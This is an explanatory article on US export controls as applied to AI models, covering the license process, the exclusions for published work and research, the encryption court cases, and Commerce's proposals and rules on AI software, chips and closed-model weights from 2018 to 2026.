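# Export controls on AI models: restricting access versus open publication

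## What export controls are and how AI capability crosses a border

An export control is a law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments use these laws mainly to keep weapons, and the machines and knowledge that help make them, away from rivals. In recent years the United States has tried to extend its controls to artificial intelligence. It has restricted the chips used to train AI models, and it issued a license requirement for some of the models themselves but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered one developer to stop foreign use of two named models, and in November 2026 it limited the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Critics say these measures achieve little while researchers keep publishing papers, code and entire models that anyone can download.

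Disputes over technology exports are older than computers. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get around the bans to build up manufacturing at home. The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress authorized the President to control exports of military equipment. Congress established a comprehensive peacetime system in 1949, as the Cold War began.

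### From the control list to the license

Most of what matters for AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, while the State Department administers a separate law for weapons proper. BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which, unlike its predecessors, has no expiration date. The bureau applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that identifies the item and is used to look up the reasons for controlling it.

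Suppose a foreign factory wants to buy a computer-controlled lathe from an American company. The company starts with the lathe's technical specifications. In the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, ECCN 2B001 covers lathes that can move along two or more axes at once under program control and that return to the same position within 0.9 micrometers along an axis shorter than one meter. (A micrometer is a thousandth of a millimeter.) A less exact lathe may still fall under ECCN 2B201, which has a threshold of 4.5 micrometers on a different measure of accuracy. Certain lathes that make contact lenses are excluded. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is designated EAR99, and in most cases it ships without a license.

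Whether the company needs a license depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use as well as the ECCN. The entry for 2B001 lists the reasons for control, which are national security, antiterrorism and, for most of these machines, nuclear proliferation. Each reason corresponds to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for every country. A mark in that column in the buyer's row means that the sale needs a license unless an exception applies, so the same lathe can need a license for one country and not for another. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and persons that it considers a risk, and sales to them need a license even when sales to others in the same country do not. Officials can also stop the sale of an item that is not on the control list if it is headed for a military use or for someone involved in weapons proliferation. Finally, Commerce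 can write privately to a single company, in what exporters call an is-informed letter, to tell it that it needs a license for a named item, destination or customer.

Once the company applies, Commerce has nine days to grant the license, give notice that it intends to refuse, ask for more information or refer the case to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial with reasons, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three levels of committee, the highest made up of cabinet secretaries. The process should finish within 90 days, though several events can pause the count and an appeal to the President has no deadline.

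For some combinations of item and destination, the stated policy is a presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse an export license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In practice this comes close to a ban, though the government does not have to declare one. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule on advanced chips and AI models that put China, Russia and North Korea under a presumption of denial, while most other countries could get chips for pre-approved data centers under a presumption of approval.

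As of 2021, a criminal violation of ECRA carried a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. A civil violation carried a fine of up to the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also bar an offender from exporting anything.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over certain items that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or equipment. In 2020 BIS used the rule to extend American controls to any firm in the world that relied on American tools to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

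Export controls also cover knowledge, which matters more for AI than the rules on physical goods such as lathes. The know-how for developing and producing the lathe has its own ECCNs, separate from the machine's. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any transmission of an item out of the country "in any manner," so emailing a drawing abroad counts just as shipping a crate does. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign person is, roughly, someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a compliance guide, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as possible deemed exports, so the lathe company might need a license to show a visiting foreign engineer its assembly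 hall. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 4% of all the license applications it received, and about 44% of them concerned Chinese nationals. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, which is why the June 2026 order extended to the developer's own staff.

Published information is the large exception. Technical information falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restricting further sharing.

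### Six routes for AI capability

AI capability is harder to locate than a lathe, which is a single object in a single country. A developer combines a method, a program, and large amounts of computing and data to produce a file of numbers, then runs that file on its own machines to answer customers' requests. A foreign user can get something of value from almost any stage of this process.

A research paper gives readers a method, with evidence that it works and sometimes enough detail to repeat it. Nobody can take the paper back once others have read it, but readers still need engineers, data and chips to build anything with the method.

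Published training code already runs, so it saves a team much of the engineering it would have to do with only a paper. The team still has to pay for training to get a model. The author can stop issuing updates but cannot recall copies.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers without permission, and can also alter it, usually by training it further on a small set of examples. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of such an adaptation at as little as $200, compared with tens of millions of dollars to train a leading model from scratch. Both figures are rough, and the $200 covers only specializing an existing model. Regulators focus on weights because whoever receives them skips the most expensive step. Weights can leave a country through open publication, transfer to a foreign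 data center, or theft, and after publication or theft the developer cannot get them back.

An API lets users send requests to a model on the provider's computers and receive answers without getting the weights. The provider can refuse a request, close an account or shut down the whole service. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, which develops the Claude models, received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers to be sure of complying. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions on June 30. No other form of transfer to millions of people can be stopped and restarted in this way. It is unclear whether API access is legally an export, since the model stays in the United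 States while people abroad use it. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) argues that rules written for goods, software and technical information crossing a border do not fit this situation well.

Users keep a model's outputs after their access to it ends. A single answer is rarely worth controlling, but millions can be used to train another model, which then acquires some of the first model's abilities. AI researchers call this distillation. A provider can forbid it and close the accounts of people who do it, but cannot retrieve the answers its model has already given. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Google's usage policies for Singapore and Hong Kong ban distillation and that OpenAI has suspended API users affiliated with the Chinese group Alibaba.

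Computing power lets the recipient train or run its own models. It can cross a border as a shipment of chips, which the seller probably cannot get back, or as a rental, in which a customer uses chips in someone else's data center over the internet. For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR because, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The November 2026 rule departs from that view. A data center can end a rental on short notice, but a customer who has finished training a model by then can download and keep the weights.

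### The dispute

Supporters of restriction argue that the strongest models can do things weaker ones cannot, some of which would help a hostile army or intelligence service, and that delaying an adversary is valuable even if it eventually catches up. The stated aims of the chip controls follow this reasoning. They are to sustain the American lead and slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defense and intelligence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a more specific reason in his June letter to Anthropic. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the two models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

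Opponents argue that export controls harm the restricting country and cause very little delay. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that limits on openly released models would be porous and would disrupt American innovation. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggests, from the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that chip controls may be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow. Others stress lost customers. Lawfare, a site on law and security, observes that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download the day after the June order, and advertised it as access without borders. Z.ai must have built the model well before the order, so the release is evidence about marketing, and perhaps about customers' worries, but it cannot show that the order created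 a rival. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that the United States should spread its technology so widely that other countries come to depend on it.

Writers on both sides conflate these arguments, which concern different things. Evidence that China makes progress without the best chips does little to establish whether a foreign intelligence service gains from an account with a leading American model, and the ease of copying open weights is not an argument about closed ones. The critics' strongest premise is that capable models will remain free to download, but even that depends partly on decisions in Beijing. Jamison cites reports that China is considering tighter limits on exporting its own most advanced models.

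Since 1969, Congress has directed the US government to consider whether foreigners can get a comparable item elsewhere when it controls an export. Under the regulations, an item has "foreign availability" if one of comparable quality is actually available from a non-American source in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. An exporter can sometimes get a license refusal overturned on this ground. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it said that the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had turned up only minor security flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a third party could check the claim.

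Applying the test to AI raises several factual questions. The most important is how far the best freely available model trails the best restricted one on the tasks that worry officials, such as finding flaws in software, and how quickly that gap closes. General benchmarks could mislead, since a model may be close behind on average but far behind on the task that matters. Quantity also works differently for software than for lathes, because anyone can copy an open model without limit, but running it for thousands of users takes chips. A country could therefore have the model but lack the means to use it at scale. It also matters how much a competent team can rebuild from papers and code alone, and how long that takes.

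A restriction causes no delay if its intended targets get access anyway, through resellers, third countries or smuggled hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes enforcement as easy to evade and expects that controls alone will largely fail to buy the United States time. The restricting country also loses sales and foreign researchers, and customers who leave during a suspension may not come back. People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about the value of a six-month delay, which may be small against a rival racing to build the same thing but large for a company patching its software before attackers get the tool.

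The hardest thing to establish is what the adversary would have done without the controls. China published a plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the United States began tightening its chip restrictions, so neither its progress since then nor its shortfalls can simply be attributed to the controls.

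## Why published papers and code are outside US export law

A researcher in the United States can post a new training method online, where readers in Beijing will find it, without asking the government, but she might need a license to email it privately to one of them. This is because the Export Administration Regulations exclude published information and fundamental research. Commerce officials wrote both exclusions and have already narrowed the one for published information twice, but the First Amendment limits how far they could narrow them.

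### What counts as published

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a person who sends such material abroad has no obligations under the EAR.

Material counts as published if the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. It can appear in a journal that charges for subscriptions, as long as anyone can buy one, or in a library open to the public, a conference talk that the interested public can attend, or a file on a public website. Peer review is unnecessary, and code in a public repository has the same status as a paper. A company that shows its code only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement has not published it, however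 many customers it has. A download page that turns away applicants from some countries is a harder case, because the regulation equates public dissemination with "unlimited distribution."

Work can also count as published before the public sees it. Authors can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors or reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, or organizers of open conferences, provided they intend it to become public if accepted. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) included an official question-and-answer guide, which said that a scientist needed no license to send a paper to a foreign journal. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication stays outside export controls even if no journal accepts it.

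The exclusion protects an author only from export law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave the example of a scientist whose Energy Department grant requires clearance before publication. If she publishes without clearance, she does not violate the EAR, but she may face penalties under other laws.

Some public material is still controlled. Classified information never qualifies as published, and encryption software has separate conditions that grew out of a legal dispute in the 1990s. In 2020, Commerce added another exception for files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced that a court had vacated an injunction that delayed the transfer of some gun files to Commerce's authority.

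The firearms exception is probably the closest existing model for a control on published AI weights. It covers a file for making a gun part because a machine can use the file immediately, but it does not cover a printed description of the same part. Officials who wanted to control openly released weights could draft a similar exception to § 734.7.

Published information is outside the EAR, but the EAR also restrict some activities of Americans anywhere in the world, including certain support for foreign military-intelligence users. An American who helped such a user apply a published method could need a license for the help, even though the method itself needs none. Treasury Department sanctions apply independently of the EAR.

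### Research intended for publication

The fundamental-research exclusion applies while the work is still under way. Under § 734.8, fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software from such research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. A Chinese doctoral student in an American university laboratory can therefore usually see unpublished results without a deemed-export license.

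The researchers must remain free to publish. A sponsor may read a draft to protect patent rights or to check for information it supplied in confidence. If the sponsor can also withhold the results, the work loses its protected status, according to guidance from the University of California. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so controlled technology that a company lends a university for a project stays controlled.

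The definition of fundamental research is not limited to universities. An older version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), treated a company's research as fundamental when, and to the extent that, its researchers were free to publish. The current text leads to much the same result, because a finding becomes subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep it proprietary. If a developer publishes a paper but withholds the training code and weights, the paper is outside the EAR while the code and weights are subject to it, even though they all came from the same experiments.

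The policy behind the exclusion dates from the Cold War, when officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were collecting American technology for military use. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University, found that much technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication were a minor source. In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which made it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." Where national security required control, agencies were to use classification and decide on it before awarding a grant, so that scientists would know the rules before they started work.

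The directive gives limited support to defenders of open AI research, who often cite it. It applies to federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it distinguishes that work from the proprietary research and industrial development that most AI companies do. Its last sentence also permits restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," and export-control acts are statutes. A contemporary article, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that let the administration tighten control again. The directive is also only a statement of executive policy, which a later president could replace. Corson's finding concerned Soviet collection before 1982 and does not show how much a modern AI paper transfers.

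### One piece of code, three disclosures

Suppose an engineer at an American laboratory emails the laboratory's unpublished code for training a language model to a colleague in Germany.

An engineer who emails code to a German colleague is exporting it. But if the laboratory intends to publish the code and the colleague is a co-author, the code is already outside the EAR and the engineer can send it freely. If the laboratory is keeping the code as a trade secret, it has to classify it under the control list. Ordinary training code probably matches no entry and would therefore be EAR99, which usually needs no license for Germany, though the laboratory would still have to check that the recipient isn't on the Entity List. Software for developing certain controlled computers has its own entries and could need a license.

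Emailing unclassified code with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export if nobody intentionally stores the code in a country under a US arms embargo. But when a foreign colleague decrypts and reads the code, the laboratory that sent it has released it to a foreign person, and that release needs a license whenever an ordinary export to the colleague would.

Next, the engineer shows the code to a foreign employee at the laboratory's office in California. Letting someone read source code on a screen counts as a release. If the code is still a trade secret, this is a deemed export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An employee who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The laboratory then checks whether the code would need a license for that country, as it did with Germany.

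The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, so the employee could receive a compiled program in California even if reading its source code would require a license. Model weights resemble object code in that people cannot read them, but when BIS gave some weights a classification number in 2025, it put them in the control list's technology group. Giving those weights to a foreign employee can therefore be a deemed export.

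Finally, the laboratory posts the code on a public repository and lets anyone copy and share it. The code is now published, so the laboratory can send it to anyone without an EAR license. It does not need approval before posting, and it has to notify the government only if the code contains an unusual kind of encryption. But if the laboratory needed a license for its earlier email to Germany and did not get one, it has still broken the law.

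Disclosing material to one person can be an offense even though publishing it to everyone is not. One justification is that controlling material everyone already has would achieve nothing. Another is that companies seldom give away what they spent heavily to make, so commercial interest keeps most valuable technology private without government help. Developers that release their model weights openly are a large exception.

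### The equivalent exemptions in Europe

Most advanced economies have similar exemptions because they coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar's General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain," basic scientific research, and the minimum information required for a patent application. A companion note exempts public-domain software. "Public domain" here means material that people can share without restriction, and copyright does not disqualify it. EU Regulation 2021/821, which binds all member states, includes the same exemptions in its control list annex.

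The European exemption for unpublished research is narrower than the American one. Wassenaar and EU rules define basic scientific research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical goal. The American test depends on whether researchers will share their results, so applied work can pass it. A university project to make training cheaper would probably qualify in the United States but might not in France.

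The European rules are looser in other respects. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so the laboratory in the example could show its code to a foreign employee in Paris without an export license. The EU also exempts public-domain encryption software and doesn't require anyone to be notified.

Europe also lacks the express American protection for submitting work to a journal. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export license, which it granted, before he published a paper in *Science* on a bird flu virus that his team had adapted to spread between ferrets. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the license, and an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question. Under the government's reading, the public-domain exemption protects a paper after publication but does not guarantee the author's right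 to publish it. The case concerned a dangerous pathogen, and an ordinary machine-learning paper is unlikely to be treated the same way.

### The encryption dispute

The United States has tried once before to stop people from publishing software, and both sides of the AI debate cite the result. Until 1996, the State Department treated encryption programs as munitions. These programs scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, and American officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use them to hide their communications.

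Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and copies spread over the internet after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for several years and closed the case in early 1996 without charges, so no court ruled on whether he had broken the law. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which readers abroad could scan or type into a computer.

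According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department replied that he needed one for his paper, his source code and a set of instructions in English. He sued, and in June 1995 the department dropped the requirement for the paper. Snuffle was partly a protest against the rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a fixed-length output that is very hard to reverse, and Bernstein showed how to build an encryption system around one.

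In late 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's regulations already excluded published software, which should have helped Bernstein, but Commerce withheld that exclusion from encryption software. It also withheld the exclusion for fundamental research and the exception for items already available from foreign sources. A person could export encryption code printed in a book but needed a license for the same code on a floppy disk.

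In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from the object code that a computer executes. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which American courts presume unconstitutional. A licensing scheme can survive if it has clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt access to a court, but Commerce's had none of these. Officials could refuse any license that did not fit "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests," a referral to the President suspended the deadline, and the applicant could not appeal to a judge.

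The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. Fletcher answered that software does not lose constitutional protection just because it also has a function. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it, not read it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. He accepted that Bernstein might have a narrower claim based on his own academic work.

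Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case over a textbook. Commerce told him that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code but would need a license for an electronic version, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also recognized that national security can outweigh free speech. The court said the government has to show that the harms are real and that the regulation will reduce them "in a direct and material way." It did not decide whether the encryption rules met this standard.

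*Bernstein* is not binding law, although advocates sometimes cite it as if it were. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case in 1999 and withdrew the panel's opinion. Commerce then changed the rules, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge in April 2000 without a new decision on the merits. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome and lost in 2003 because he lacked standing. *Junger* remains good law, but it offers less protection than the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion did.

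The rule change of January 2000 matters more in practice than either case. *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS), allowed for open-source development by easing controls on source code that anyone could use without a licensing fee. Publishers had to tell the government where to find the code, and an archived BIS procedure required this notice in writing by the time of export. Since 2021, according to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, only code with "non-standard cryptography" has needed a notice, which is emailed to BIS and the National Security Agency. The term covers proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted. Open-source projects rarely contain any, because publishing a method generally takes it out of the definition. Those that do must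 send the notice but don't have to wait for a reply.

The Commerce Department has never accepted that encryption code is mainly speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still justifies controls on encryption software by its ability to encrypt, regardless of any ideas it may convey.

### How far the precedent extends to AI

The encryption cases strongly protect AI papers. Even the State Department dropped its attempt to license Bernstein's paper, and a license requirement for machine-learning papers would resemble the Ninth Circuit panel's hypothetical license for mathematicians' equations. Training code is nearly as well protected. Like Snuffle, it shows other specialists how a method works. It also does nothing useful until someone supplies data and computing power, just as Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function.

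No American court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The argument that they are not is that the Ninth Circuit panel protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and nobody reads billions of numbers. The panel expressly declined to say whether object code deserves the same protection. But researchers exchange weights to study how models work and to check each other's results, and the panel's reasoning depended on how specialists in a field use a medium. A court could accept that argument for a model shared among scientists and reject it for one that a company releases as a product.

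A developer who convinces a court that model weights are speech might still lose. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that computer code is speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could make the same argument for restricting weights that help users break into computer systems.

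The outcome would then depend largely on the evidence. *Junger* requires a real harm and a rule that reduces it, so the critics' argument about freely available models could matter in court as well as in policy. If people can download a comparable Chinese model, the government will struggle to show that blocking an American release prevents much harm. *Bernstein* cited a stricter test for outright bans on publication, from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the *New York Times* won the right to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in that case would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government did not claim that Snuffle met this test. A general concern that a rival will build better AI over several years would probably fail it, though proof that a particular model could disable a power grid might pass.

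The licensing procedure would also be open to legal challenge. The encryption regulation still uses the standard that the panel considered too vague, and the President still has no deadline for resolving a dispute over an application. A license requirement for publishing weights would be more likely to survive a challenge if it set specific criteria and gave applicants quick access to a judge.

The precedent helps least with closed models, because Bernstein wanted to publish his work, whereas a company that keeps its weights secret wants to sell access to the model. The company could still argue that its model's answers to foreign customers are speech, and the Ninth Circuit panel did accept that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience raises First Amendment concerns. But neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* involved such a commercial service.

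The encryption dispute is also a limited guide to how well controls work for AI models. Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages, and PGP fit in a book and ran on a personal computer. The weights of a leading AI model are far too large to print, which makes theft and private transfer somewhat harder. Their size makes little difference once a developer has posted them online, since large organizations can easily download and store them. BIS avoided the practical and constitutional problems in 2025 by limiting its license requirement for weights to unpublished models.

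## Commerce's proposals to list AI as a controlled technology, 2018–2024

Published AI research falls outside export law, but AI companies never publish much of what they make, and Commerce can add that material to its control list. Congress pushed the department to consider doing so in 2018. Over the next six years Commerce asked the public about eleven branches of AI, controlled one narrow kind of image-analysis software, and began planning restrictions on closed models.

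### The test in section 4817

Section 1758 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817) directs the President to run a permanent process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and missing from the government's existing lists. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments take part. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational."

Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how export controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. Most arguments against AI controls rest on one of these points. But the law sets no threshold, so officials could still list a technology that China already has if they thought other reasons outweighed that.

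Once officials identify a technology, Commerce must require a license to export it to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Under the deemed-export rule, American laboratories would usually need a license to share it with their Chinese employees too. Commerce can impose a control before writing a regulation by sending a single company an is-informed letter, and it relied on section 4817 against Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce doesn't have to require licenses for a finished product that a company generally offers its customers.

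Commerce may not use the section to control anything protected by 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), part of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind American economic sanctions. That provision exempts "information or informational materials," such as publications and films. Commerce can narrow its own exclusion for published material by amending the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but only Congress can change the IEEPA exemption.

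### The 2018 notice

In November 2018 BIS published an advance notice, a request for comments that comes before any proposed rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) set out 14 categories of technology, from biotechnology to hypersonics, in which officials would look for specific items to control. The AI category had eleven subcategories:

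- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing, such as machine translation
- planning, such as scheduling and game playing
- audio and video manipulation, such as voice cloning and deepfakes
- AI cloud technologies
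- AI chipsets

Most of these are whole fields of research, and companies all over the world were already selling products based on them.

BIS asked seven questions: how to define an emerging technology, how to identify the ones that matter to national security, where to look for them, whether it had left out any categories, how far each technology had developed in the United States and abroad, how controls would affect American leadership, and whether there were other approaches, such as waiting until a technology reached a certain maturity. Two of these match considerations in the statute. None asked directly whether controls would stop a technology from spreading, although BIS said it was looking for technologies "for which effective controls can be implemented."

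BIS said in the notice that it did not want authority over anything outside the EAR, such as fundamental research. Its proposal concerned unpublished technology, such as a company's proprietary training methods, which then needed an export license only for embargoed countries, state sponsors of terrorism, and restricted users or uses.

### What the commenters said

Some commenters objected that much of the AI on the list was not an emerging technology. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2019), a digital-rights group, noted that companies had used expert systems for almost 40 years and that parts of natural language processing dated from the 1950s. It took this point from the Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank whose comment was mainly about lost sales. The think tank expected the vast majority of AI uses to be civilian and warned that restrictions would cost American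 companies business that foreign firms could pick up.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended open repositories in its *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce*. It argued that American companies led the market for the tools on which others build AI, partly "through open-source software libraries like TensorFlow and Keras," and that the government should therefore be "very cautious about erecting barriers" to such platforms. R Street was claiming that the United States gains when foreigners build on American code, which differs from the argument that open publication makes controls futile. Because TensorFlow and Keras are published, a listing would not have applied to them directly, but it could have harmed them indirectly, for example by leading foreign developers to distrust American tools in general.

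The Council on Governmental Relations and four other associations commented jointly on behalf of universities in *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. According to the American Institute of Physics' summary of the responses, the universities wanted more academics on Commerce's advisory committees. Scientific societies welcomed the exemption for fundamental research but still expected controls to harm a wide range of work. Their concern had some basis, since the exemption does not cover controlled technology that companies lend to universities.

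Sam Weiss Evans, a researcher who studies how governments handle security concerns about new technology, proposed the most demanding standard. He wrote in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* (2019) that up to four years can pass between identifying a technology and getting other countries to control it. He recommended defining only the narrowest band of technology that the United States would certainly have and other nations would certainly lack for that long. No published AI method could meet this standard, and few unpublished ones would, because officials would have to predict what foreign laboratories could invent on their own.

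Not everyone opposed controls. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) of substantial security risks if democratic nations lost their lead in AI. BSA, which represents software companies, called Congress's concerns legitimate but wanted officials to keep the United States "the global hub for innovation." Engine, which represents startups, asked for narrow controls that other countries would share.

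### The 2020 control on geospatial software

In January 2020 Commerce controlled one kind of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) applied to software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used on images, to analyze geospatial imagery such as satellite photographs. The software was controlled only if it did all of the following:

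1. It gave the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and extracting examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. It adjusted the positive examples to a common scale, color and rotation.
3. It trained the network on the examples.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

An intelligence analyst could use such a program to mark a few missile launchers in one photograph and then search thousands of others for more. The rule did not cover a program that found launchers just as well but had no graphical interface. It also did not cover general libraries like TensorFlow, because they were not specially designed for this purpose.

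The rule was much broader geographically, requiring a license for exports to every country except Canada. Officials reviewed applications case by case, and the only license exception was for US government agencies.

Commerce did not explain why it defined the software so narrowly, but the procedure it used is a likely reason. It placed the software in a temporary class of ECCNs, created in 2012, for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that officials want to control for foreign policy reasons. Classifications in this class last one year unless Commerce extends them, and the government has to propose the same control to the relevant international group, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar's members would be much more likely to agree to control a specific tool than computer vision as a whole.

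It is less clear whether the rule came out of the 2018 process. The law firm White & Case (2020) described it to clients as the bureau's first emerging-technology control. But Commerce issued it under ECRA's general authority and did not cite section 4817, which covers emerging technologies. That section calls for a comment period as part of identifying a technology, whereas Commerce put the rule into effect immediately and took comments afterwards.

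Commerce extended the control for a year, through January 5, 2022, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's notice *Export controls for geospatial imagery software extended*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued another rule on the control, effective January 6, and by then was calling the software an emerging technology. The classification was temporary, and the software would become EAR99 when the extensions stopped unless Commerce moved it to a permanent entry.

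### Why no general AI listing followed

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticized Commerce for collecting comments on emerging technologies, and in 2020 on foundational ones, without producing the lists Congress wanted, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on emerging and foundational technologies still not in place*.

The statute's considerations largely explain the delay for AI. An entry for natural language processing would have covered unpublished code for translation services and spam filters as well as anything an intelligence agency might want. Companies would have needed licenses to share that code with Chinese customers, and often to let Chinese engineers work on it in California. Chinese companies already had their own language software, and anyone could read the main research papers. Such an entry would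 have done badly on all three considerations. A narrow entry could avoid most of these problems, but officials would have had to know which AI tools mattered militarily before the tools were widespread, and they identified only one they were willing to name.

Hardware was easier to control. In *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association noted that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to study the subject, had recommended controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in 2020 and 2021, but not on models. Commerce imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. The 2018 notice had listed chipsets last among its eleven AI subcategories, just after cloud services, the subject of the November 2026 rule on rented computing power.

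### The 2024 plan for closed models

By 2024, leading AI companies were spending heavily to train individual models whose weights they kept private, which gave Commerce a more obvious item to control. Export law let the companies sell those models to almost any foreign customer. In May, Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (2024) reported that Commerce was considering restricting exports of closed models. Government and private-sector researchers worried that adversaries could use the models to launch cyberattacks or create biological weapons.

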